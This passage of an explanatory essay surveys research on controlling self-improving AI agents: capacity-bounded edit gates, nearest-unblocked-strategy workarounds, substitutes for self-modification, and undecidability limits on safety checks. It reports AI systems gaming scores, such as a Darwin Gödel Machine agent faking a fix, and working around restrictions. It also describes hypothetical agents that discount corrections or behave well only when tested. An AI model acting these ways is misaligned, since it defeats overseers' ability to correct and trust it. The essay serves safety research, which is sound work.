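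The theory also covers changes to the training procedure, but only under a condition that few self-improving agents would satisfy. Wang and colleagues show that capping the total size of the training steps limits the average gap between an agent's performance on its training examples and on new ones. Their proof requires that replacing one training example wouldn't alter the schedule of steps. An agent that adjusts its schedule in response to its training results can break that condition.

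### How many edits the rule allows

Under the Two-Gate rule, improvement within a fixed family has to end, because each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least the margin τ, and the error cannot fall below R*, the lowest attainable in the reference family. If the first predictor has true error R(h₀), the number of accepted edits is at most (R(h₀) − R*)/τ. For example, if the agent starts with an error of 0.30, the lowest attainable error is 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the limit is 0.20/0.02 = 10 edits.

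In practice nobody knows R*. Since an error can't be negative, one can replace R* with zero and still be sure that the gates will accept no more than 15 edits. A margin of 0.01 would double both limits. The formula doesn't restrict how many edits the agent proposes, and the gates might have to reject thousands.

Such a limit could be useful for control. Ten accepted changes are few enough for engineers to study each one, and when the agent has used them up, people can decide whether to collect more data and approve a larger family. But the rule excludes many worthwhile changes. An edit that made the agent twice as fast, or made its reasoning easier for people to follow, would fail the validation gate if it didn't also improve accuracy.

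Confining improvement to approved paths may sacrifice less than it appears to if closed training loops stall on their own. Chen and colleagues describe an argument by Hector Zenil that a language model training on its own output can't improve without limit unless it has a continuing supply of outside information or a way of building symbolic models that current systems lack. People who control the supply of data and computing power would then be well placed to set up a checkpoint. That checkpoint would miss some of what a coding agent learns, because the agent gets new outside information every time it runs a program and sees whether it works.

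### Bounding the whole envelope

An approval process could easily go wrong by checking each version's capacity separately. Suppose every version of an agent contains one fixed predictor, but the permitted edits can replace it with any other. A single predictor can label a point in only one way, so each version has a VC dimension of zero. But the envelope contains every predictor the edits can reach, which is all of them, so its VC dimension is infinite. Each version would pass its check even though the process as a whole had crossed the boundary.

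Wang and colleagues therefore require a bound on the union of everything the agent can reach. The same applies when an agent changes several parts of itself. A limit on its memory and another on its tools may each look strict, but a tool that can use the memory may give the agent abilities that neither limit accounts for. Separate limits are enough only if together they imply a bound on that union. Drexler's services would also need such a bound.

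Nobody has a practical way to calculate such a limit for a realistic agent. An engineer can count a network's layers or a program's tools, but the theorem applies only if that count gives an upper bound on the capacity of all the permitted designs taken together. Wang and colleagues consider the main open problem to be finding measures that remain valid when components are combined. A cautious measure might block nearly every improvement, and a lax one would void the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the agent can alter the gates.

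### Learning well and having good goals

The theorem protects an agent's ability to learn from data, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's goals are good. Suppose a criminal trains an agent to predict which people will fall for a scam. The agent could pass both gates ten times, keep every statistical guarantee and reduce its error from 0.30 to 0.10, which would make it a more reliable tool for fraud even though it stayed on an approved path.

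The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Self-improving agents tend to violate that assumption. As the coding agent gets better, customers will bring it harder problems, and it will read some code that it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues say that changing or interactive data would require different proofs, though they expect a limit on the envelope to remain important.

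Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) connect learning more directly to control in a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that a self-modifying agent must behave acceptably now and also remain "teachable", meaning that after any permitted sequence of changes, people can still correct it and the correction will carry over to new situations. Corrections are a kind of data, and people can supply only so many. An agent with far more capacity than the corrections can constrain may treat each one as an isolated exception. Suppose engineers give the coding agent 50 examples of private files that it must not copy. It might learn to protect private files in general or only those 50.

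An agent could become unteachable without any wish to resist. In one example, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its learning rule to give corrections less weight. It keeps getting better at its task, so ordinary tests reveal nothing wrong, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. The researchers who proposed this example reproduced the general pattern in a small synthetic study, where visible performance barely changed while corrections had less and less effect. They don't claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

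The capacity gate doesn't guard against this danger, because it blocks only excessive growth. An agent might save space by discarding distinctions that its task doesn't reward, such as the difference between a user who consents and one who merely fails to object. That edit could lower its capacity and improve its score, and so pass both gates, but people would then have trouble teaching the agent about consent. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a minimum level of learning ability, some capacity reserved for future corrections, and regular tests in which people give the agent a batch of corrections and measure how far its behaviour changes. A company could start running these tests before anyone proves a theorem about the envelope.

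## The view that blocking routes is not control

A ban on editing code, a wait between generations and the Two-Gate rule all work by blocking particular changes. Sceptics object that blocking a change does not remove the system's reason for making it. They argue that if a system has many routes to a result and people close one, it will take another.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the problem in general terms. Suppose an AI chooses plans by their results and prefers plan X. Its designers dislike X, so they add a penalty that makes X unattractive. The AI then picks the best remaining plan, which is likely to resemble X, because whatever made X score well usually makes similar plans score well.

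The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. It now understands enough to consider giving people heroin, and starts planning to. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which the AI administers heroin.

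The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the list of prohibited drugs, so it considers researching a new one. After some work, they find a way to penalise the AI for forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, so it plans to have a separate machine do it. When they extend the penalty to all machines, it plans to pay people to do it. They then extend the penalty to people, with an exception for acceptable practices in psychiatric hospitals, and the AI plans an advertising campaign for heroin. When they penalise that too, it goes back to taking out the garbage.

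All seems well until the AI is so capable that nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices that it could keep people happy by altering their brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates and looking after their twitching bodies.

Some invented scores show why each fix looks like a success. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and telling jokes 20. The penalty cuts heroin to −10, and cocaine becomes the best plan. The AI returns to telling jokes only once the programmers have penalised every harmful plan scoring above 20 that it can currently think of. They then cannot infer anything from its good behaviour about the plans it will think of next. Self-improvement makes the problem worse, because a smarter AI can think of more plans.

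According to the entry, the outcome could be better if the AI keeps checking unfamiliar plans with its users, hides nothing from them and lets them edit its goals. In that case, though, the improvement would come mostly from the AI's openness, and the list of penalties would add little.

Arbital expects the problem to recur only under three conditions. The AI must search for plans by their results, or in some other way that can turn up a plan similar to a blocked one. The domain must be too rich for designers to describe every similar plan, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough, because designers who make a program avoid the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role. Chess is too large to inspect, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers never need to patch their definition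 of winning.

Human behaviour offers a rough parallel. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the new law.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that sensible people wouldn't build such an AI. A design that maximises one thing and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties looks "totally doomed" to him. He takes the argument as a reason to avoid AIs that maximise an explicitly defined goal. The entry's author bets that the alternatives would also search for a maximum somewhere. Current practice leaves this open. Developers don't write an explicit goal such as a formula for happiness into a language model, but reinforcement learning still favours whatever earns a high score, and developers still patch the results.

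### A war game whose rules changed

Eurisko, an early self-improving program by Douglas Lenat, was subject to this kind of patching in a war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts how Lenat entered it in the 1981 American championship of Traveller, a game in which players follow hundreds of pages of rules to design a fleet within an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most human players built about 20 agile ones. In its first match it lost 50 ships but sank 19 of its opponent's 20, and it won the tournament easily.

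The rules required each fleet to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that a fresh ship from the rear could replace a damaged one at the front. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had tried it only in desperation. The directors disliked the result and slowed the exchange from 1982 onwards. Lenat wrote that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid making the whole fleet less agile.

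The directors rewrote the rules for the 1982 tournament and published the final version only about a week beforehand, but Eurisko still won. According to Johnson, they then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

Lenat helped the program by reading its results each morning and weeding out mistakes, and he took about 60% of the credit for the win. Exploiting the rules is also part of the game, so the program was not defeating a safeguard. Still, a written rulebook should be easier to patch than the real world, and even so the directors' patches opened new gaps.

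### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong explores whether an AI could learn from its patches instead of merely obeying each one. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and they add a rule each time. Armstrong would have the robot treat these rules as examples and work out what they have in common. It would probably conclude that it shouldn't break vases, which also covers colours nobody has listed.

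He hopes the method could apply much more widely. Given rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, an AI might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether people could supply enough examples, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. In a later comment, he says he no longer really agrees with the post.

Other commenters discuss when the method would work. One points out that neural networks tend to find the simplest pattern that fits their data, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that the simplest pattern may be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data very well.

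Arbital adds that a simple word can have a complicated boundary. The set of molecules that count as "poisonous" has a very irregular shape, and a few examples won't show where its edges lie. Today's language models weaken this objection, because they have learned how people use such words from vast amounts of text. Armstrong's method should therefore work fairly well for familiar ideas such as damage to property. It is less promising for self-improvement, where people have few examples of changes that make an AI harder to correct and no settled concept that covers them. A model might also understand the rule and still not follow it.

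### Substitutes for self-modification

A ban on self-modification usually targets one route, in which the agent edits its own files. Suppose a company keeps its coding agent's harness and weights on a machine the agent can't write to. That closes the route completely, but other changes can have much the same effect as editing those files.

The agent's job is to write software, so it could write another agent as its successor. The AI in Conitzer's experiment trained a new model without touching its own code, and the happiness AI similarly planned a separate machine to give people drugs. A ban that covers only the agent's own files does not apply to a new system built in a different folder.

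The agent could also start and instruct helper programs, called sub-agents. Each may be no more capable than the original agent, but a group can finish larger jobs. The agent decides how to divide the work, and a better division makes the group more capable without changing any of the models.

Finally, the agent could change what it learns while it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools as it works on a software problem. Memory can also change an agent, sometimes for the worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent work through programming problems for three rounds and save a summary of useful strategies, while its weights stayed the same. In a safety test, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process and 54.4% when given the saved strategies.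 The success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Those strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, and nobody had set out to weaken the agent's refusals. The agent would have complied with a ban on changing its weights. Shao and colleagues also tested agents that make tools and reuse them later. Even those built on leading models produced and reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76% of cases.

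These agents were working as their designers intended, so the results show that substitutes exist but not that a restricted agent would look for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes unintended actions by Claude that had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

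### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A frozen model can also improve a great deal through changes to the code around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own code and tests whether the changes help. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead has to prove that they help, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for instance, may help an agent in one setup but confuse it in another.

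The system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. At each step, a fixed procedure picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping weaker versions proved useful because performance dipped twice along the line of descent to the best agent.

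After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the system had given itself a more precise editing tool and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5%. A company that had frozen the weights to hold capability steady would still have seen the success rate more than double.

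Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent that made the changes could not change itself. It still improved the agents it worked on, but the gains soon tapered off.

A separate run shows how a rising score can mislead. The language model sometimes made up results for tools it had never used, and the experimenters wanted the system to fix this. They gave each agent a score of up to 2, depending on how well it avoided the problem. One agent earned 1.67 by partly solving it. Another earned a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving it, and broke an explicit instruction to do so. The experimenters had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code.

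Eurisko had produced a smaller example of the same behaviour four decades earlier. Lenat noticed a rule whose recorded worth kept rising, which suggested a valuable discovery, but all the rule did was raise its own rating. In both Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the selection process favoured a high score however the program obtained it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also had an instruction, but nothing enforced it.

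The experimenters did enforce other limits. They ran every agent in isolation with a time limit and recorded each change, and they found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. They also did not let the system change the procedure that manages the archive, because that would have taken too much computing power, but they suggest allowing it in future. Removing another such limit in the Darwin Gödel Machine led to the self-rewriting meta-agent of *Hyperagents* (2026). Limits like these can disappear without any effort by the AI, because researchers remove them to get a more capable system.

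### Six designs and seven arrows

A small graph makes the sceptics' argument exact. Take six possible designs for the coding agent:

- **S** is the present agent.
- **T** has better tools.
- **M** has a long-term memory.
- **H** directs a group of helpers.
- **R** can retrain its own model.
- **X** ignores its maintainers' corrections, and the company wants to avoid it.

An arrow means that a single change turns one design into another. The company knows of seven arrows: S→T, S→M, T→H, M→H, T→R, H→X and R→X. They form three paths from the present agent to the bad one: S→T→R→X, S→T→H→X and S→M→H→X.

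The company worries most about retraining, so it deletes R→X, but the agent can still reach X through H. No single deletion would be enough, because the paths S→T→R→X and S→M→H→X have no arrow in common. The company needs a cut set, a group of arrows whose removal breaks every path to X. The table compares the first attempt with three cut sets.

| Arrows deleted | Designs still reachable | Unlisted arrows that would each reopen a path to X |
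|---|---|---|
| R→X | All six | X is already reachable |
| R→X and H→X | S, T, M, H, R | 3 |
| T→R and H→X | S, T, M, H | 6 |
| S→T and S→M | S | 3 |

The last column matters because the company may have missed some arrows. Six designs allow 6 × 5 = 30 arrows, and the company has listed seven. Suppose it deletes R→X and H→X, which is enough if the list is complete. But suppose an agent with a long-term memory can gradually accumulate notes that lead it to ignore corrections, much as saved strategies gradually reduced refusals in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. That adds an arrow from M to X, so the path S→M→X still leads to X. An unlisted arrow from S or T to X would also leave a path open.

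Deleting T→R and H→X is more fragile, because the company must now keep the agent out of both R and X. An unlisted arrow to either one from any design the agent can still reach would defeat it. Deleting S→T and S→M looks the most drastic, but an unlisted arrow from S to H, R or X could defeat it too.

That last cut also stops all improvement. If the company wanted the better tools of design T, it has avoided X without getting them.

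Real systems are much harder to map. The 20 optional edits from the earlier example give just over a million designs and about a trillion possible arrows between them. Most of those arrows may not exist, but nobody could check them one by one.

### Forbidding steps and forbidding end states

Deleting an arrow forbids one step from one design to another. The company could instead forbid X itself by rejecting any change that produces it, whichever design the change starts from. That rule covers the arrow from M to X even though nobody listed it. A bound on the policy-reachable envelope also restricts end states in this way.

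A gate can forbid retraining by detecting retraining runs. Forbidding an end state, such as an agent that will ignore corrections, is harder because the gate has to detect such an agent, and undecidability results rule out a method that does this correctly for every program. Memory adds to the difficulty because it builds up during ordinary work and nobody submits it for approval, so the company would have to test the running agent at intervals as well as examine each proposed edit.

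The description of X can have gaps too. Suppose a seventh design, Y, accepts corrections during tests but ignores them otherwise. A rule against agents that fail the correction test would exclude X but admit Y, so the nearest unblocked strategy would be to end up at Y, a similar end state. The company needs a property that excludes both X and similar designs, and a way to check for it that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

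Limits on the size of each change have a similar weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two such limits. Developers can penalise a model during training for behaving too differently from an earlier version, or they can limit how much of its written instructions changes in each revision. Only the penalty restricts behaviour directly, and only if developers measure the difference accurately. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but can reverse what the model does.

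### When blocking works

Blocking works when people have a complete list of routes. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes experiments with an agent trained to play a game in which players can lie. Once it was trained, the researchers penalised lying. Lies fell to near zero over 5,000 games, and the agent played no worse. The researchers could identify every lie, so the penalty covered them all. The agent's training was also over, so it couldn't adjust its strategy in response. A self-improving agent could, so this result is encouraging mainly for systems that have stopped learning.

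Outside enforcement also helps. The agents could not modify the isolated environment around the Darwin Gödel Machine, whereas the instruction in the separate run depended on their compliance. But outside enforcement protects only what it covers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that preventing an agent from inspecting stored answers stops it from cheating by reading them, but leaves other routes open.

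A restriction can have gaps and still hold if the system has no motive to search for them. A translation service gains nothing from reaching the internet, so a small hole in its firewall may go unused for years. The coding agent may have more reason to look, because outside information would help it fix bugs. An agent with no motive can still get through a gap by accident. In one case, saved strategies for fixing bugs made an agent more willing to write harmful code.

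Arbital recommends keeping an AI within a set of approved strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. In the graph, an arrow nobody has approved is then forbidden by default. The approved paths of the previous section have this advantage over a ban, provided that the agent can change only through the gate. But the company loses any good change that nobody thought to approve.

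### Whether any method could give people control

Some sceptics think the problem is not limited to blocking routes. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He regards limits on capability as temporary at best, and points out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle.

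He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

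Yampolskiy argues that none of these guarantees both safety and control. Explicit control can be dangerous, and he argues that it can't be complete, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys the order by obeying it. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, and the AI might serve what people would want if they were wiser. But he thinks those wiser people would differ so much from us that their wishes wouldn't be ours. The two intermediate kinds trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

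The paradox shows only that no system can satisfy every possible order, including contradictory ones, which is less than Yampolskiy needs. A car that ignored "Disobey!" but stopped reliably whenever the passenger asked would still give the passenger the control that matters. The trade-off is more troubling, because a system that follows orders will follow harmful ones too unless it judges for itself which to refuse. People accept imperfect compromises of this kind with many technologies, but Yampolskiy replies that partial safety isn't enough when a failure could end humanity.

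He also draws on control theory, the mathematical study of how to steer changing systems. One of its results, the law of requisite variety, is that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. A thermostat connected only to a heater, for example, can't cool a room on a hot day. In a related theorem, Conant and Ashby state that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

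This conclusion doesn't follow for narrow kinds of control. A jailer can keep a grandmaster in a locked cell without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's chess moves. Unpredictability does matter if the prisoner can escape in ways the jailer hasn't considered, and a superintelligence would presumably find more of those than a grandmaster would. The theorems therefore make it unlikely that people could direct everything such a system does, but they leave open whether a few well-chosen limits could hold.

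Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, describes what a proof of impossibility would have to establish. It could show that an AI can't modify itself or move to new hardware many times while keeping its goals stable, with a known and low total chance of failure. Or it could show that programmers can't reliably tie the AI's goals to the results they intend. Neither the "Disobey!" paradox nor the control theory shows either of these. Yudkowsky adds that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

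Yampolskiy's own conclusion leaves some room for restrictions. He thinks people might find a balance by giving up some of an AI's capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with limited risk. He also quotes Christiano, who sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible but thinks a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would make people more likely to agree not to build dangerous systems.

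## Whether an automated check can stop bad changes and pass good ones

A company that forbids an end state, such as an agent that ignores corrections, needs a gate that detects every form of that state. When changes arrive faster than people can read them, the gate has to be a program. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change it should reject, and complete if it never rejects a change it should accept. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The disagreement is about how close a program can come to having both.

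### Harm and the halting problem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can take any program and always finish with the right answer about whether it has a given behaviour, if some programs have that behaviour and others lack it. Printing the word "yes" at some point is one example. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so a gate can still count a program's lines or search its text for a forbidden command.

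Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. For any program that is harmless on its own, one can write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original stops, so a perfect check for harm would also solve the halting problem. Therefore no such check can exist. For instance, a program might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and delete every customer's files if it finds one. To judge that program, a perfect check would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

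Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and conclude that containing it is "incomputable". The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstates this result. The theorem shows only that no single procedure works for every program.

CSER, a research centre that studies existential risk, objects in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to check only particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER grants that such an AI might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

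Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify programs from highly restricted classes, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change will need a general programming language and must take the state of the world as its input. This seems to overstate the need for a general language, because people can write many useful programs in a language where every loop has a fixed limit. A company could insist on such a language for the parts of a system that matter most. The restriction would be harder to impose on a coding agent, whose job includes running customers' programs, though the agent could run each one under a time limit.

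Their definition of containment is also demanding. The control strategy must be both sound and complete, meaning that it stops the machine whenever the machine would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A company that ran only programs proved harmless would never run a harmful one, but it would still fall short of this definition.

The paper's discussion of "busy beavers" helps show what is still possible when a problem is undecidable. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols among all those of its size that eventually stop. No single procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size. A procedure can exist for any given size, but the procedures must get more complicated without limit as the size grows. Even small machines can be hard to analyse, such as one with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

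### A candidate that turns bad when accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers gates for self-improvement specifically. The gate takes the current agent and a proposed replacement, and always finishes with a yes or no. The replacement is an improvement if its true score is higher than the current agent's. In the main proof, an agent's true score is 1 if it finishes a certain task with the right answer, and 0 if it gives a wrong answer or never finishes.

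They prove that no such gate is both sound and complete by constructing a candidate that defeats it. Suppose the present agent scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and a full description of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem shows is possible. When it gets the task, it first runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, the candidate gives the wrong answer, so the gate is not sound because it has accepted something no better than the present agent. If the gate rejects it, the candidate gives the right answer, so the gate is not complete because it has missed an improvement.

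Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate and that their tools are classical. They add a method for constructing the candidate, a formal version of an agent that predicts its evaluator and behaves accordingly. They also checked their main theorems in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

The gate also fails a weaker requirement, that it pick some improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. The list can consist of a similar candidate followed by endless copies of the present agent. That candidate does badly if the gate picks it, and is the only improvement on the list if the gate picks anything else or nothing. Dividing the work among several agents, with one proposing changes and another reviewing them, doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate the whole group.

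Letting the gate flip coins doesn't avoid this limit, even though a candidate can't predict the flips. Suppose such a gate always finishes and, on any candidate, makes a mistake at most a third of the time. It can then use only finitely many sequences of flips on each candidate. An ordinary program could run the gate on all of them, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, and no such gate exists.

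Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an agent to build the candidate on purpose, but an agent that sees enough of the gate's decisions can learn to predict them. The guarantee is still false, because the candidate still exists. None of this applies to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program of this kind.

A cautious company could reject the defeating candidate and lose very little. The theorem shows that a sound gate must miss some improvements, but not how many useful ones the company would lose.

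### Tests with a time limit

The defeating candidate works only if its running time is unlimited. Real gates set limits, such as one hour of testing per candidate, at most 100 candidates, and a cap on the time spent producing each one. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can then test every candidate and return an improvement whenever the list contains one. The defeating candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than an hour, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

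Testing every sequence of observations is often impractical. An agent that receives one of ten observations at each of 20 steps could face 10²⁰ sequences. The proof for agents that interact with their surroundings also assumes that the program can calculate the probability of each observation, which it can't do for a customer's next request.

The guarantee also covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how that score can be misleading. Suppose a company tests its coding agent on six tasks and allows an hour for each. The original version solves all six but takes slightly more than an hour on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each later version finishes one more task within the hour but loses the ability to do another.

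| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate measures every version correctly and accepts all three changes, yet the agent ends up half as capable as it was. This is drift, the gradual loss of a wanted property over changes that each passed their check. No version contains a copy of the gate or tries to deceive it. The Two-Gate rule would not prevent this if its validation tests had the same time limit, because it would then also protect the measured score.

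A two-hour test would reveal the loss after the first change. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine checks and a longer one occasionally. They do not say how fast an agent could drift if it adapted its proposals to the schedule of longer tests. A longer limit also helps only with failures that take too long to appear in a short test. It would not expose an agent that writes code customers find hard to maintain, unless the score included maintainability.

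### Small risks over many changes

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people could settle for an approximate check, with an error rate that can be made as small as they like but not zero. That may be good enough for a single decision, but a self-improving system needs many. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines how the errors add up.

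Scrivens describes a gate by two rates. The first, δₙ, is the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe. The second, the true positive rate TPRₙ, is the chance that it accepts the nth change if that change is safe. In a process that never ends, the values of δₙ should add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The values of TPRₙ should add up to infinity, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

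These conditions conflict when the gate is a classifier, such as a trained model that predicts from certain features of a change whether it is safe. Safe and unsafe changes often have similar features, so a stricter classifier rejects more of both. Scrivens expresses this as the bound TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and both C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap.

Suppose the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the average for safe changes one standard deviation higher. The bound then holds with C equal to about 2.72 and β equal to 2/3. If the company allows a risk of 1/n² at the nth change, the total risk is about 1.6 however long the process runs. But TPRₙ can be at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and those limits add up to less than 10. Even if the process never ended and every proposed change were safe, the gate would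 accept fewer than ten changes on average.

The proof covers only risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. A risk of 1/(n ln² n), starting from the second change, also has a finite total but shrinks more slowly. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may meet both conditions when risk shrinks this slowly, and in the bell-curve example it does. So the conditions are not strictly incompatible, although the classifier would accept a smaller and smaller share of safe changes.

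### Eighty-seven acceptances in a million

The more useful result for a company is an upper limit on what a classifier can achieve over a fixed number of changes, which holds even if the risk per change shrinks slowly. Suppose there are one million proposed changes, the average safe and unsafe scores are one standard deviation apart, as before, and the total risk budget is 1. The best policy is to spread the risk evenly, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each unsafe change. The classifier must then accept only changes that score at least 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, or 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in every million safe changes score that high.

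The gate would therefore accept about 87 changes if all million were safe, and fewer if some were not. Even a budget of 1 is not especially cautious, because the gate would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change if every proposal were unsafe. To accept half of the safe changes, the company would have to lower the threshold to the average for safe changes, and the gate would then also accept about 16% of the unsafe ones.

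The ceiling depends on how well the classifier separates good changes from bad ones. Increasing the separation from 1 to 3 raises the ceiling from 87 to about 40,000. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots. Even at 0.091, the ceiling for a million changes is less than two.

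The same paper tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Seventeen kept accepting unsafe changes, and the other accepted some before it began rejecting every change. Two of the 18 classified every training example correctly and still accepted unsafe changes afterwards. However, these changes were random adjustments to the network's weights, which give a classifier little information about whether they are safe. An edit to a coding agent's harness has a purpose and readable text, so a good reviewer might separate safe edits from unsafe ones much better. The experiments did not include such edits.

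### The verifier's half a million

Scrivens instead proposes a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe. If the robot's original path stays at least 0.326 units from every obstacle, and changing the network's weights moves the path by at most 44.57 times the size of the change, then any change smaller than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, leaves the robot clear of every obstacle. The verifier only has to measure how far the new weights are from the original ones. The guarantee covers only the start and target positions that someone has already checked.

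The limit on classifiers assumes that every group of changes with some safe members also has unsafe ones. That assumption is false close to a controller with a safety margin, so the limit doesn't apply there. It also wouldn't apply to a classifier that happened to accept the same region, but the proof gives people a reason to trust that the region contains nothing unsafe.

Scrivens credits the verifier with accepting about 500,000 of a million proposed changes, compared with 87 for the classifier. The 500,000 figure assumes that half of all proposed changes pass. In Scrivens's experiments with the robot, about half pass when the typical adjustment to each weight is 0.00033. When it is 0.01, the size used to test the classifiers on the robot, fewer than one in a million passes, so the verifier would lose its advantage. The comparison therefore uses much smaller changes for the verifier than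 for the classifier.

Those half a million accepted changes would also all lie in the same small region around the original weights, so they couldn't take the system far. To go further, someone has to check a new starting point thoroughly and calculate a new region around it. Scrivens did this ten times with the robot and improved its performance by about 10%, but in the run the paper describes in detail, the robot's clearance from obstacles fell from 0.357 to 0.050, leaving less and less room for further changes. In a harder test with a simulated arm, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. The method relied on an estimate of how sensitive the arm was to changes, which can be too low.

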